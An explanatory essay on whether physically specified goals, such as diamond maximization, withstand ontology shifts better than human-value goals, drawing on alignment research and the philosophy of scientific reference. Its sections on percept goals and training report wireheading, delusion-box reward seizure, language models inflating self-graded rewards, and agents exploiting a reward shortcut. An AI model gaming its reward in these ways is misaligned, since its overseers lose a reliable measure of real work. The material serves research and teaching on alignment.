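# Are physically specified objectives more robust to ontology shift than human-value objectives?

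## What is an ontology shift, and how can it break a goal?

In AI research, an agent is anything that acts to bring about a goal, and most capable agents act on a model of their surroundings. The things and properties in that model are the agent's ontology. A chess program's ontology contains pieces and squares, and a household robot's might contain rooms, furniture and people. (Philosophers use the word more broadly, for the study of what exists, as Pärnpuu explains in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016).) An agent that learns may find its first model inadequate and replace it. An ontology shift is a change in an agent's world model that replaces the things its goal refers to. An ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts of two parties, such as a human and an AI, at one time, and can exist even if neither learns anything new.

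AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, disagree about which goals best survive such a shift. Some think physically specified objectives should survive better than human-value objectives, whose terms concern what people want, what is good for them, or what is right. Physically specified objectives, such as a quantity of diamond or a strawberry on a plate, use terms from physics, chemistry, or measurable position and shape. Others reply that physical goals have the same ambiguity, or that human preferences are the easier target.

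*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011), the paper that opened the subject, describes an agent that knows classical physics and must keep a region of space at a set temperature. Its goal is a utility function, which scores each state of the world by the region's temperature, and the temperature depends on how the atoms move. Then the agent adopts quantum physics. Atoms are no longer clearly defined objects in the new model, which may not include them at all, so the utility function has no input. This happens even though the region hasn't changed and the goal never involved anyone's welfare. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. The agent can't plan towards its old goal until it works out what that goal means in the new model.

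Temperature is a fairly easy case, since physicists do have a notion of it in quantum theory. But they knew what they used temperature for when they extended it to quantum theory, and a formula over the motion of atoms doesn't contain that knowledge. Finding what a goal's old terms should now refer to is called rebinding. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Ontology identification*, which calls the general problem "utility rebinding" and describes it as unsolved.

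An agent with no procedure for rebinding may stop working. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around a house, using a world model made of everyday objects. A prankster upgrades the model to particle physics, so the utility function no longer receives the list of objects it needs as input, and the program crashes. A crash is probably one of the better outcomes. *Ontological Crisis*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, also considers an agent that reworks its preferences into something harmful, perhaps without anyone noticing until it acts.

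New fundamental physics is rare, but *Ontology identification* argues that ontology shifts should cause trouble well before an agent discovers any. A realistic agent's model has several levels, so it reasons about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. If the agent finds a way to represent the same material with less computation, the new representation can replace the entries that a goal refers to, even though the laws of physics stay the same.

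### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc also proposed a way to translate a goal from an old model, O₀, to a new one, O₁. The method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each time step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new hidden state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the transition probabilities, and a single table A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The agent's sensors and available actions are the same in both models.

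The old utility function U accepts only states of O₀, so the method is to find a map φ from new states to old ones. The agent scores a new state s by applying U to the corresponding old state, which makes the new utility function U(φ(s)). If the correspondence is uncertain, φ gives a probability for each old state, and the new score is the average of the old scores weighted by those probabilities.

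The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wanted the choice to depend on the structure of the two models and never on the labels of their states. If the models are identical apart from labels, φ should just be the relabelling, and if they are nearly identical it should be nearly that. The test is how well each model can simulate the other, and it needs a second map from old states to new, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Take a state of the new model, translate it into the old one, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about sensor readings. The method picks the pair of maps that makes this total as small as possible:

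Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, which is zero when the two agree.

De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five cells. A simple hill-climbing search, run ten times from random starting points, settled on several different answers, and the best of them was this:

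| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

So the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would have told it to. The goal survived a change in the number of things in the world without a programmer stepping in.

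The right end has its own sensor reading, so the agent can recognise the goal state by looking, and that anchors the map. The interior cells all look alike, so their translation is much looser. If the new middle cell is translated into the old model and back, it returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, while each end cell returns with near certainty. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give the new second cell a score of 1 and the middle cell 0.503. The middle cell's score comes from how well the two models predict each other, and it has no connection with what anybody wanted from the second cell.

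De Blanc stated plainly that the method is ad hoc, works only for this class of models, and becomes intractable when they are large. It also doesn't handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or an agent whose sensors change, so it doesn't cover the temperature example that motivated it. In a 2011 LessWrong thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought that choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was premature. Another asked why the measure of fit should be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is asymmetrical, and the paper gives little argument for it. Any translation by composition also gives two new states the same score if they correspond to the same old state, so the translated goal can't reflect any difference that the old model left out, however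 much people might care about it.

### Why not define the goal over sensor readings?

The agent's percepts, the readings from its sensors, are one part of its ontology that stays fixed as it learns, so a goal that mentions only percepts never needs rebinding. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, for example, maximizes the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. If the temperature agent were likewise told to keep the thermometer reading at 20 degrees, learning quantum physics would not change what the instruction means.

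The drawback is that the agent now has a reason to look after the thermometer but no reason to look after the room. De Blanc rejected percept goals because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for those effects. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalized this concern, as Hibbard (2012) describes in *Model-based Utility Functions*. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. With the box, a reward-seeking agent can give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Without it, the agent averages some lower reward r. If P is the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, then using the box is worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most rP + (1 − P). If r is 0.5, using the box is the better choice once P exceeds two thirds, and the agent can bring P arbitrarily close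 to 1 by exploring. Hibbard notes that these arguments fall short of complete proofs. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein (2014) likewise argued that if agents are scored on their observations, the highest scorers are likely to be the ones that seize the observation channel.

There is some experimental support. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models to answer a question and then grade their own answer. ("Wireheading" means tampering with one's own reward.) When its own grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B reached a reward of about 0.95 on a summarization task with an accuracy of about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward. The other model, Mistral-7B, also inflated its grades on arithmetic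 but still got 75% of the sums right, so being able to corrupt the reward doesn't always stop a model from doing the task. The experiment also gave the models control of the reward channel, which a real agent might first have to find.

Hibbard's own remedy was to let the agent learn a model of its environment and then define the goal over that model. In one worked example, the environment has three hidden on/off variables. The agent observes two of them, can overwrite both observations, and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. The third is a latent variable, meaning the agent infers it but never observes it directly. Overwriting the observations would make the agent worse at guessing the third variable, so it leaves them alone. The result is attractive, but Hibbard offers only two such examples and no general proof. The designer also has to specify the goal's target by a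 description ("the variable that is not observed"), which may fit several things in the learned model or nothing at all. Hibbard expected designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that would match. Perhaps they do, but an ontology shift changes the model, and a description that matched the old model could fail to match the new one.

### Two distinctions that the debate often merges

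People who compare physical goals with human values often pair a small physical goal, such as putting a strawberry on a plate, with a vast human one, such as the flourishing of humanity. These goals differ in scope as well as subject. A task is a goal of limited scope that an agent can finish with bounded effort, while an open-ended goal always leaves more to do. Both kinds of goal can be physical or concern human values.

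| | Bounded | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Physically specified | Put one strawberry on a plate | Make as much diamond as possible |
| Human-value | Get John Smith healthy by Friday | Make human lives flourish as much as possible |

The diamond goal is the standard test case in *Ontology identification*. The John Smith goal is Hibbard's example with a deadline added, and the phrase "flourishing humans" comes from Soares and Fallenstein. The divisions between the cells are not sharp. De Blanc's temperature goal covers a limited region but has no end date, and a doctor could restate much of John Smith's health in terms of blood counts and scans.

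If the strawberry goal turns out to be safer than the human flourishing goal, that could be because strawberries are physical or because one strawberry is a small request. Only comparing goals within a column isolates the effect of physical terms. The case for task-directed AGI, a general AI that takes on limited jobs, rests largely on the limited goals in the left-hand column, and much of it would apply to the John Smith goal as well as the strawberry goal.

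### Stating, binding and training

"Robust" is ambiguous as well, because giving an AI system a goal involves three separate jobs:

1. Stating: write down the property that should hold in the world.
2. Binding: find that property in the agent's world model, and find it again whenever the model changes.
3. Training: produce a system that actually pursues the property.

Soares and Fallenstein treat specifying beneficial goals and designing agents that reliably pursue a given goal as different challenges, and they treat ontology identification as a separate technical problem. Their example is again diamond. Someone can define diamond exactly as an arrangement of atoms and still have no way to tell how much diamond a world model represents when that model is an arbitrary computer program.

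Training can fail even when the objective rewards the right behaviour. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a small grid world to fetch a key, open a door and reach a target. Besides the reward for finishing, the agents earned a bonus for relieving three artificial "needs", and in some runs they could press a button that reset those needs directly. Because the bonus was capped, an episode that never reached the target could earn at most 0.75 in total. In the settings with the button, every layout Metoyer sampled had a route to the target that earned at least 1.46, so the best policy presses the button once or twice and then finishes the task. The trained agents finished it in 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Most of the agents with the button had learned little, and their actions stayed close to random.

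A system can also fail at this stage through goal misgeneralization, which means learning a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended one elsewhere. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) distinguishes this from other failures of generalization because the model remains competent. Neither kind of failure requires a change in the agent's ontology.

The claim that physical goals are more robust may therefore be true of one job but not another. The number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms is much easier to define than a flourishing life, which makes the physical goal easier to state. De Blanc's temperature goal was also easy to state, but its binding failed.

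## Would "make as much diamond as possible" survive new physics?

Diamond should survive new physics better than temperature, since its definition seems exact down to the atom. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem of writing a program that would create as much diamond as is physically possible. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded (sharing electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The score for a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way, with time defined as in relativity so that observers moving at different speeds agree on the total.

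Yudkowsky picked diamond to isolate one difficulty. If an agent built to promote human flourishing went wrong, its builders might have described flourishing badly, or described it well but failed to connect the description to the agent's model of the world. Diamond leaves little room for a bad description, so any trouble should come from connecting the description to the model. The simplest version of the problem also gives the agent unlimited computing power, a computer that nothing else in the universe can interfere with, and no rival agents. These assumptions leave mainly the ontology identification problem, which is how to give an agent a goal that keeps referring to the same things in the outside world while its model of that world changes in unforeseen ways.

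Even so, the description took two attempts. The page specified carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours until a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked whether it should be four. Atoms with three make graphite, so maximizing the first version would have produced graphite instead of diamond.

### Where is the diamond in a predictive program?

AIXI, Hutter's idealized reward-maximizer, considers every program that could predict its sensor readings and rewards from its actions. Shorter programs start with more weight, and a program gains weight when its predictions come true. AIXI then takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

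To make AIXI pursue diamond instead, a programmer would need a function that takes any of these programs and returns the amount of diamond in the world it models. Nobody knows how to write that function, because the programs share only a format for inputs and outputs. If the agent has a webcam, the programmer knows which output bits are predicted pixels, but the program's working memory could use any representation, even if it contains a model of every atom. *Ontology identification* gives an extreme case, in which a program predicts well by simulating a universe where an advanced civilization works out what the webcam will show next. To count diamonds, the function would have to find that civilization and decode its thoughts, and this would work only if the civilization had kept a count. A goal about pictures of diamonds would be easy to write, but it would fail in the same way as the thermometer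 goal.

### An agent that can only conceive of atoms

An obvious response is to allow only hypotheses that a programmer can read. *Ontology identification* describes an imaginary agent of this kind, called AIXI-atomic, whose programmers know the physics of about 1910 and nothing about the inside of the nucleus. Every hypothesis it considers is a simulated universe of classical atoms, written in the same format. A carbon atom appears as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the 6s whose list contains exactly four other 6s.

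The article makes the programmers' task easier by assuming that their classical rules reproduce everything anyone has observed so far and that the agent knows how to convert simulated light into webcam readings. On each turn, the agent weights the possible universes by their simplicity and fit with its data, calculates how much diamond each action would lead to in each universe, and takes the action with the highest weighted average.

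Then the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. People would want it to conclude that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, but none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. It has to explain the readings with a universe of classical atoms, and the simplest one that fits probably contains an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. Everything that people call carbon would then be data in that computer's memory, where the utility function finds no 6s. So the agent tries to make diamond in the outer universe that it thinks contains the computer.

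Yudkowsky does not guess what such an agent would do, but it could be harmful. If there is any chance that events here affect the outer universe, the agent has some reason to gather resources and find out how.

AIXI-atomic's predictions would still look fine, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains why good prediction is a weak safeguard. If a Bayesian agent gives a hypothesis h a starting probability of π(h), its total logarithmic prediction loss can exceed that of h by at most −log π(h), even if the true world is missing from the agent's list of hypotheses. This guarantee doesn't cover the agent's estimates of latent variables, which may be bad. The amount of diamond in the universe is a latent variable, since the agent only infers it from what the webcam shows. AIXI-atomic could therefore pass every test of its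 forecasts and still be entirely wrong about how much diamond there is.

Adding quantum universes to the list doesn't fix this by itself. Suppose the old utility function returns zero for those universes because it finds no objects of type 6 in them. Let p be the probability that the agent still gives to worlds with fundamental carbon, and D the amount of diamond in such a world. The expected score of an action a is then

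E[U | a] = (1 − p) × 0 + p × E[D | a]

The first term is zero for every action. If the agent's actions don't affect p, then p scales all the scores equally without changing their order. Even at a probability of one in a billion, the agent would choose as if it were certain that carbon is fundamental. In effect, it values only diamond made of carbon atoms that have no parts.

Teaching the goal by example can run into the same problem. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines programmers who label outcomes by how much diamond they contain and hard-code a tool that finds the atoms in the system's first world model. When the system switches to a model built from protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool finds no atoms. The system becomes indifferent between all outcomes under the new model, so its actions depend only on the tiny probability it still assigns to carbon being fundamental.

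### Bad definitions and failed rebinding

The missing step is rebinding, in which the agent moves its goal from type-6 objects to nuclei with six protons and carries on making diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a longer version of Yudkowsky's article, reports that there are no candidate formulas for doing this. That is a slight overstatement, because de Blanc's method covers small finite models, but it does not help with a universe of quantum fields.

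The 2015 definition of diamond already does some of the rebinding, since it mentions protons, neutrons and relativistic time. A definition of this kind survives the shifts its author already knows about, so this one would probably still work after an agent discovers the nucleus. But it doesn't define a proton. If the author adds that protons consist of quarks, then quarks need a definition too, and physicists have worked with quantum fields for only about a century.

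Two worked examples, neither of them from Yudkowsky's articles, help to separate a failure of rebinding from a plain mistake in the definition.

In a molecule of neopentane, the central carbon atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms, so it satisfies the definition. But neopentane is a gas at room temperature, and a bottle of it contains no diamond. The definition is wrong even under the chemistry it uses, without any new discovery, and its author could fix it by requiring a large connected lattice of such atoms.

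For a maximizer the error is also fairly harmless. Only one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms scores, while nearly all the atoms in a large diamond do, so an agent with limited carbon would still prefer diamond. (Lonsdaleite is more awkward. It is a rare form of carbon in which every atom also has four carbon neighbours, in a different stacking, and it would score as well as diamond does.)

Isotopes raise a different problem. About 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has one more neutron than the usual carbon-12. AIXI-atomic's programmers have never heard of neutrons, and their model represents both isotopes with the number 6. Once an agent like theirs learns nuclear physics, it has to decide whether "carbon" covers both isotopes or only the common one. The old definition, which worked in the world as the programmers understood it, doesn't settle the question.

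Suppose the agent settles on carbon-12 alone. An atom now counts only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12. If the isotopes mix at random, the probability of that is

0.989⁵ ≈ 0.946

So an ordinary diamond loses about 5.4% of its score. By separating the isotopes first, the agent could get almost 98.9% of its carbon to count, about 4.5% more than without sorting. It would presumably build separation plants, which an agent that accepted both isotopes would have no reason to build.

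This is rebinding, since both readings are compatible with the physics and with everything the programmers wrote down or could have meant. *Ontology identification* makes the same point with carbon-14, and compares the choice to deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person. The 2015 definition settles the choice by allowing any number of neutrons. But *Ontology identification* also suggests that a program might look for carbon in a world model by searching for something with six electrons, six protons and six neutrons, and that search would find only carbon-12. Someone writing about this problem can miss the choice, so a programmer could easily miss it too.

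### The trouble can start before any new physics

*Ontology identification* describes a hypothetical programmer who wants to find the concept of carbon in an AI's world model. The programmer shows the AI's webcam some graphite, some carbon nanotubes and a diamond, sees which parts of the model respond, and connects the utility function to the part that represents carbon. Then the AI recodes its model to save computation, and the utility function now reads whatever has replaced carbon in that part of the model.

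How soon this problem matters depends on the agent's design. It disappears if the agent's representation of everything relevant is fixed. Arbital adds that programmers might also cope if the AI runs on known algorithms and its representation changes slowly enough for them to read the updates, and it lists this among the problems that people are more likely to avoid in practice. In 2016, Pärnpuu did not yet consider it a practical problem, because programmers could still intervene manually whenever a model changed. That is less reassuring for large neural networks, because their programmers did not write the representation.

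### What could do the rebinding?

The most popular idea is to define the goal at a higher level of a multi-level world model, which describes the same things at several scales and keeps links between the descriptions. An agent might have a concept of diamond as a certain hard, sparkling material, linked to a lower-level description of it as carbon atoms. When the agent discovers the nucleus, it revises the lower level and repairs the link as part of ordinary learning. If the goal is to make more of whatever the hard, sparkling material turns out to be, the goal should still apply after the revision.

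*Embedded Agency* suggests that human values already work like this. Everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, and people can keep their values through drastic changes in low-level physics because they never defined them at that level. Jewellers, for example, did not need to change their trade when Rutherford discovered the nucleus. This counts against the idea that physical precision makes a goal robust. Describing diamond in terms of atoms made it easy to define, but also tied the goal to the level that physicists keep revising. A goal about hard, sparkling material would have survived the discovery of the nucleus, but cubic zirconia might also satisfy it.

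No one had a formal theory of multi-level models when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, and both said one was needed. The levels don't correspond neatly and can contradict each other. A contradiction may mean only that the higher level is an approximation, or it may mean that one of the levels is wrong. *Embedded Agency* also leaves open, in a footnote, what happens to values if the high level changes radically.

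Another approach is to define diamond as the cause of certain observations, such as a set of labelled photographs. But a photograph of a diamond has many causes, including the light that reached the camera, the stone, and the geological pressure that formed it. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a small version of this problem. The game of life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and a glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that travels diagonally across it. In the paper's example, scientists see only the readings from two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they fired independently, the second would fire 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%. The scientists suspect a moving object and train a model to predict the readings.

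ARC proposes to search that model for the explanation of the excess, which is roughly that a glider sometimes forms and nothing gets in its way. A new pair of signals counts as a glider if the same explanation applies to it. The scientists never need to know that a glider has five cells, just as a diamond goal of this kind would not need to mention protons, and ARC thinks the approach would also work for finding a strawberry in a model of quantum field theory. But the explanation includes how gliders usually form, so if an unusual mechanism produces one, the test flags it as an anomaly. ARC suggests fixing this by looking for the latest common cause of the two signals, but isn't sure that will work. The problem would be serious for a diamond maximizer, since nearly all the diamond it made would come from processes that no training example included.

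The agent could also ask its programmers whenever it is unsure, which would help with isotopes. However, its idea of a programmer is also part of its world model, and *Ontology identification* points out that a bad enough shift could leave it unable to find any programmers to ask.

### Does an agent with a fixed prior ever face the problem?

Someone could object that AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis. If an agent's prior and utility function use the same fixed terms, the agent can't abandon its ontology. New data may confuse it or lead it to build an elaborate explanation from the old parts, but its utility function still applies to every world it can conceive. On this view, the utility function never needs rebinding, and only agents that replace one ontology with another, like de Blanc's, have a problem.

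The objection is right about how such an agent works. But its builders wanted diamond in the actual universe, and the agent they built has a well-defined goal about a different one. That may well be worse than a crash. De Blanc also set such agents aside for a practical reason, which is that an agent with a fixed ontology "is not a very powerful agent".

A better version of the objection would start with a broad prior. De Blanc suggested that a programmer could define the goal in one ontology that people understand and have it translated into all the others before switching the agent on. Learning physics would then only move probability between theories in which the goal already had a meaning. This avoids a crisis while the agent is running, but someone still has to do the translating, and the list of ontologies has to include one that fits the real world. A list of all possible programs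 would include one, but nobody can find diamond in most of those programs, and a list limited to readable theories may leave out the one that fits, as AIXI-atomic's did.

Yudkowsky hopes for something in between, a "transparent prior". This would be a language that could describe any computable world, but with enough structure (causes and effects, or categories of similar objects) that a program could search any hypothesis for diamond. Even then, the best hypothesis might be a causal network that simulates some other program, which would again leave the programmer with a hypothesis they couldn't read.

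### From diamond to human values

Arbital concludes from this that people who can't solve ontology identification for diamond probably can't solve it for much more complicated values. This seems right for goals that a programmer writes directly into a world model. A goal of human flourishing would have all of diamond's binding problems, and the programmer would also have to define flourishing.

The argument is weaker as a general claim because it assumes that diamond is at least as easy to identify in a new ontology as human values are. Physics keeps revising the level of description that the atomic definition of diamond depends on, but it has mostly left unchanged the level that includes people and their welfare.

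A commenter on Arbital's page argued that the whole problem is an artifact of the diamond example. Diamond is so easy to define, the commenter said, that researchers write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it, which everyone agrees is hopeless for real values. If an agent instead learned what "programmer" means from its perceptions, the same learning process should let it work out what a programmer is under a new physical theory, and its beliefs about the word would probably adjust along with its beliefs about physics. The commenter did accept that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem. Soares had a related idea, in which the system keeps its labelled examples and reinterprets them whenever it finds a better world model, but thought this needed new ideas before anyone could formalize it. Human learning offers some encouragement, since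 people pick up each other's concepts from very few examples and can often tell when someone else has understood, as a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *implications of automated ontology identification* pointed out.

This reply shows that the failure of a hard-coded diamond goal tells us little about learned values. But it doesn't favour human values over diamond, since an agent could learn "diamond" from examples too. It also doesn't solve the isotope problem, because examples collected before anyone knew about neutrons can't show whether carbon-13 counts, however the agent reinterprets them.

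Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on Yudkowsky's page that diamond might not be much easier than "what we really care about". If he is right, an exact physical definition helps much less than it seems to, which counts against the view that physical goals are more robust. It would also weaken the argument that human values must fail if even diamond does, because that argument assumes diamond is the easy case.

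## Which concepts carry over from one picture of the world to the next?

The history of science offers some evidence on whether diamond is an easy case, because scientists replace their ontologies too. When a theory changes, they have to decide what each old term now refers to, which is the same task as rebinding a goal. Some terms have kept their reference, others turned out to cover two different things, and a few turned out to refer to nothing. How exactly scientists had defined a term doesn't predict very well which of these happened.

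### Terms that survived, split or disappeared

The concept of temperature survived changes in the theory of heat. Many eighteenth-century physicists thought heat was a fluid. Their successors explained it by the motion of molecules and later by quantum statistics, but the same thermometers stayed in use throughout. Physicists could therefore check that they were still measuring the same thing, whereas de Blanc's agent had only its formula. The concept of water also survived. People knew water as the stuff in rivers and rain long before chemists found that it was H₂O, and the discovery gave them no reason to look for a different substance when they wanted water.

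In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the stones people called jade were two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, with different compositions and crystal structures. Jewellers still sell both as jade. They could instead have kept the name only for nephrite, which Chinese craftsmen had carved for thousands of years, and the earlier use of the word would not have made that a mistake.

Mass is a more worrying case for physically specified objectives, since few terms had a more exact use. Newtonian physicists believed that an object's momentum equals its mass times its velocity, and also that its mass is the same for every observer. In special relativity no single quantity does both. Proper mass is the same for every observer but gives the wrong momentum at high speed. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum but grows with speed. If m₀ is the proper mass, v the speed and c the speed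 of light, the relativistic mass is

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

The philosopher Hartry Field discussed this case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that there is no fact about which of the two quantities Newtonians meant, and that their word partially referred to both.

For Newtonians this made no practical difference. The Earth travels round the Sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so its proper and relativistic masses differ by only about five parts in a billion. But suppose an agent has the goal of giving a steel ball as much mass as possible. (This example isn't Field's.) If "mass" means proper mass, the agent should add steel. If it means relativistic mass, the agent can also accelerate the ball, which doubles its score at 87% of the speed of light.

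Chemists once thought that things release phlogiston when they burn, and that a metal turns to powder by losing it. They dropped the concept altogether after Lavoisier's experiments showed that the metal takes in oxygen instead. An agent told to fill a jar with phlogiston would then have what Pärnpuu calls a warrantless goal, like looking for a sister who doesn't exist. But an agent told to "dephlogisticate" some iron could carry on, because the chemists had been describing a real process, which we now call oxidation.

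*Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (Schurz, 2011) uses phlogiston and mass to illustrate a theorem about when terms carry over from one theory to the next. If an old theory and its replacement both succeed in some domain, then under certain conditions the terms responsible for the old theory's success correspond to terms in the new one. The correspondence holds within that domain, which fits what happened to mass. Either successor, rest mass or relativistic mass, would do at low speeds, and the choice between them mattered only at speeds no Newtonian had studied.

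### What fixes the reference of a term?

The descriptions people associate with a term often turn out to be wrong, which is a problem for the natural view that the term refers to whatever fits them. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. In 1750, a person on Earth and a counterpart there could have had the same thoughts about what each called "water" while referring to different liquids. On this view, a kind term refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples, even if nobody knows what that nature is. Saul Kripke defended a similar view in lectures in 1970, arguing that gold would still be gold if its yellow colour turned out to be an illusion.

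This would suit an agent with a goal well. If an agent with a goal about water discovered that water is H₂O, it would learn what its goal had referred to all along, and the goal would never lose its referent.

But the view may make reference too easy. If "phlogiston" refers to whatever is responsible for burning, then it refers to oxygen, and the chemists who believed in phlogiston were right that it exists. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, presents this as one half of a dilemma. The other half is that purely descriptive theories can't explain how terms keep their reference when a theory changes. Hao proposes a hybrid, in which a term refers through a causal description that includes the relevant experimental conditions.

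Samples also belong to many kinds at once. A strawberry is a fruit of a particular species, a piece of a plant, a food and a lump of mostly water, and each of these kinds has some underlying nature. Further samples rule out some of the unintended kinds but never all of them. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as", because a speaker has to point at the thing *as* a strawberry. The isotope choice for diamond is an example, since a natural diamond is a sample of carbon and also, almost entirely, of carbon-12.

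Thomas Kuhn doubted that reference survives a scientific revolution as Putnam supposed. Physicists often say that Newton's laws follow from Einstein's at low speeds. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn replied that the resulting equations may look like Newton's, but "mass" in them still means Einstein's mass, which can turn into energy, unlike Newton's. Kuhn called such theories incommensurable. They can still be compared, as *Meta-Incommensurability* points out, since it is sometimes obvious which theory predicts better. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* concludes that the reference of a kind term can change, but that Kuhn's side has not conclusively shown that a change of theory causes this.

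An agent with a goal needs to do more than compare predictions, because it could be certain that the new theory is better and still not know what its goal now refers to. It would help to know in advance which terms will carry over to the new theory. For physics, *How theoretical terms effectively refer* (Rivat, 2025) proposes testing whether people can specify what a term refers to while staying within the range of conditions where the current theory is accurate. Temperature in a kettle would presumably pass. But an agent that maximizes something has a reason to leave that range, as the steel ball example shows.

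### Natural abstractions

Some alignment researchers have looked for an answer more in the structure of the world than in words. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth developed, is that this structure will lead many different minds to roughly the same high-level concepts. The AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) covers an early version about "information at a distance". Most facts about individual molecules in a gas make no difference to anything far away, but the gas's temperature and pressure do, so a mind with limited memory would probably keep track of those.

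Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, watch two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of a gas or two batches of coin flips, and make the same predictions about them. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob, and the two latents may be quite different. The theorem gives the conditions under which Alice can be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent could in principle work out the value of hers.

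It uses two properties of a latent:

- **Mediation** means that the latent explains everything the two parts have in common. Once someone knows its value, seeing X₁ doesn't help them to predict X₂: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy** means that either part is enough to work out the latent's value: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

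Redundancy is enough to guarantee that Bob's latent determines Alice's. Suppose Alice reads the value of her latent from X₁ and then again from X₂. The two readings always agree, but they are also independent given Bob's latent, because X₁ and X₂ are. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither has any uncertainty left, so Bob's latent must already fix the value. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, and Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. He could equally use X₂, so her latent has to be a function of X₂ too, which is the redundancy condition.

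The result also holds approximately. Write H(A | B) for the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains once someone knows B. Write I(A; B | C) for the information that A and B still give about each other once someone knows C. Then

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λᴮ) + H(Λᴬ | X₁) + H(Λᴬ | X₂)

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof along these lines. The first term on the right measures how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation, and the other two measure how far Alice's falls short of redundancy. So the translation can exist even if Alice's latent doesn't mediate. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the person's concept can leave out most of what the two parts share, as long as it is redundant and the AI's model fully explains the connection between the parts.

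### A gas and a coin

Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. X₁ and X₂ are the positions and velocities of the molecules in two separate regions. Either region gives a good estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Collisions quickly scramble everything else, so the regions are roughly independent given the temperature, which means that temperature also mediates between them.

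However, a property can be hard to detect unless the region is large enough. In the standard theory of gases, a temperature estimate from the motion of N molecules has a typical relative error of √(2/(3N)). For a single molecule, the error is about 80%, which makes the estimate almost useless. For a cubic micrometre of air, which contains about 25 million molecules, the error is about 0.016%, or a twentieth of a degree at room temperature.

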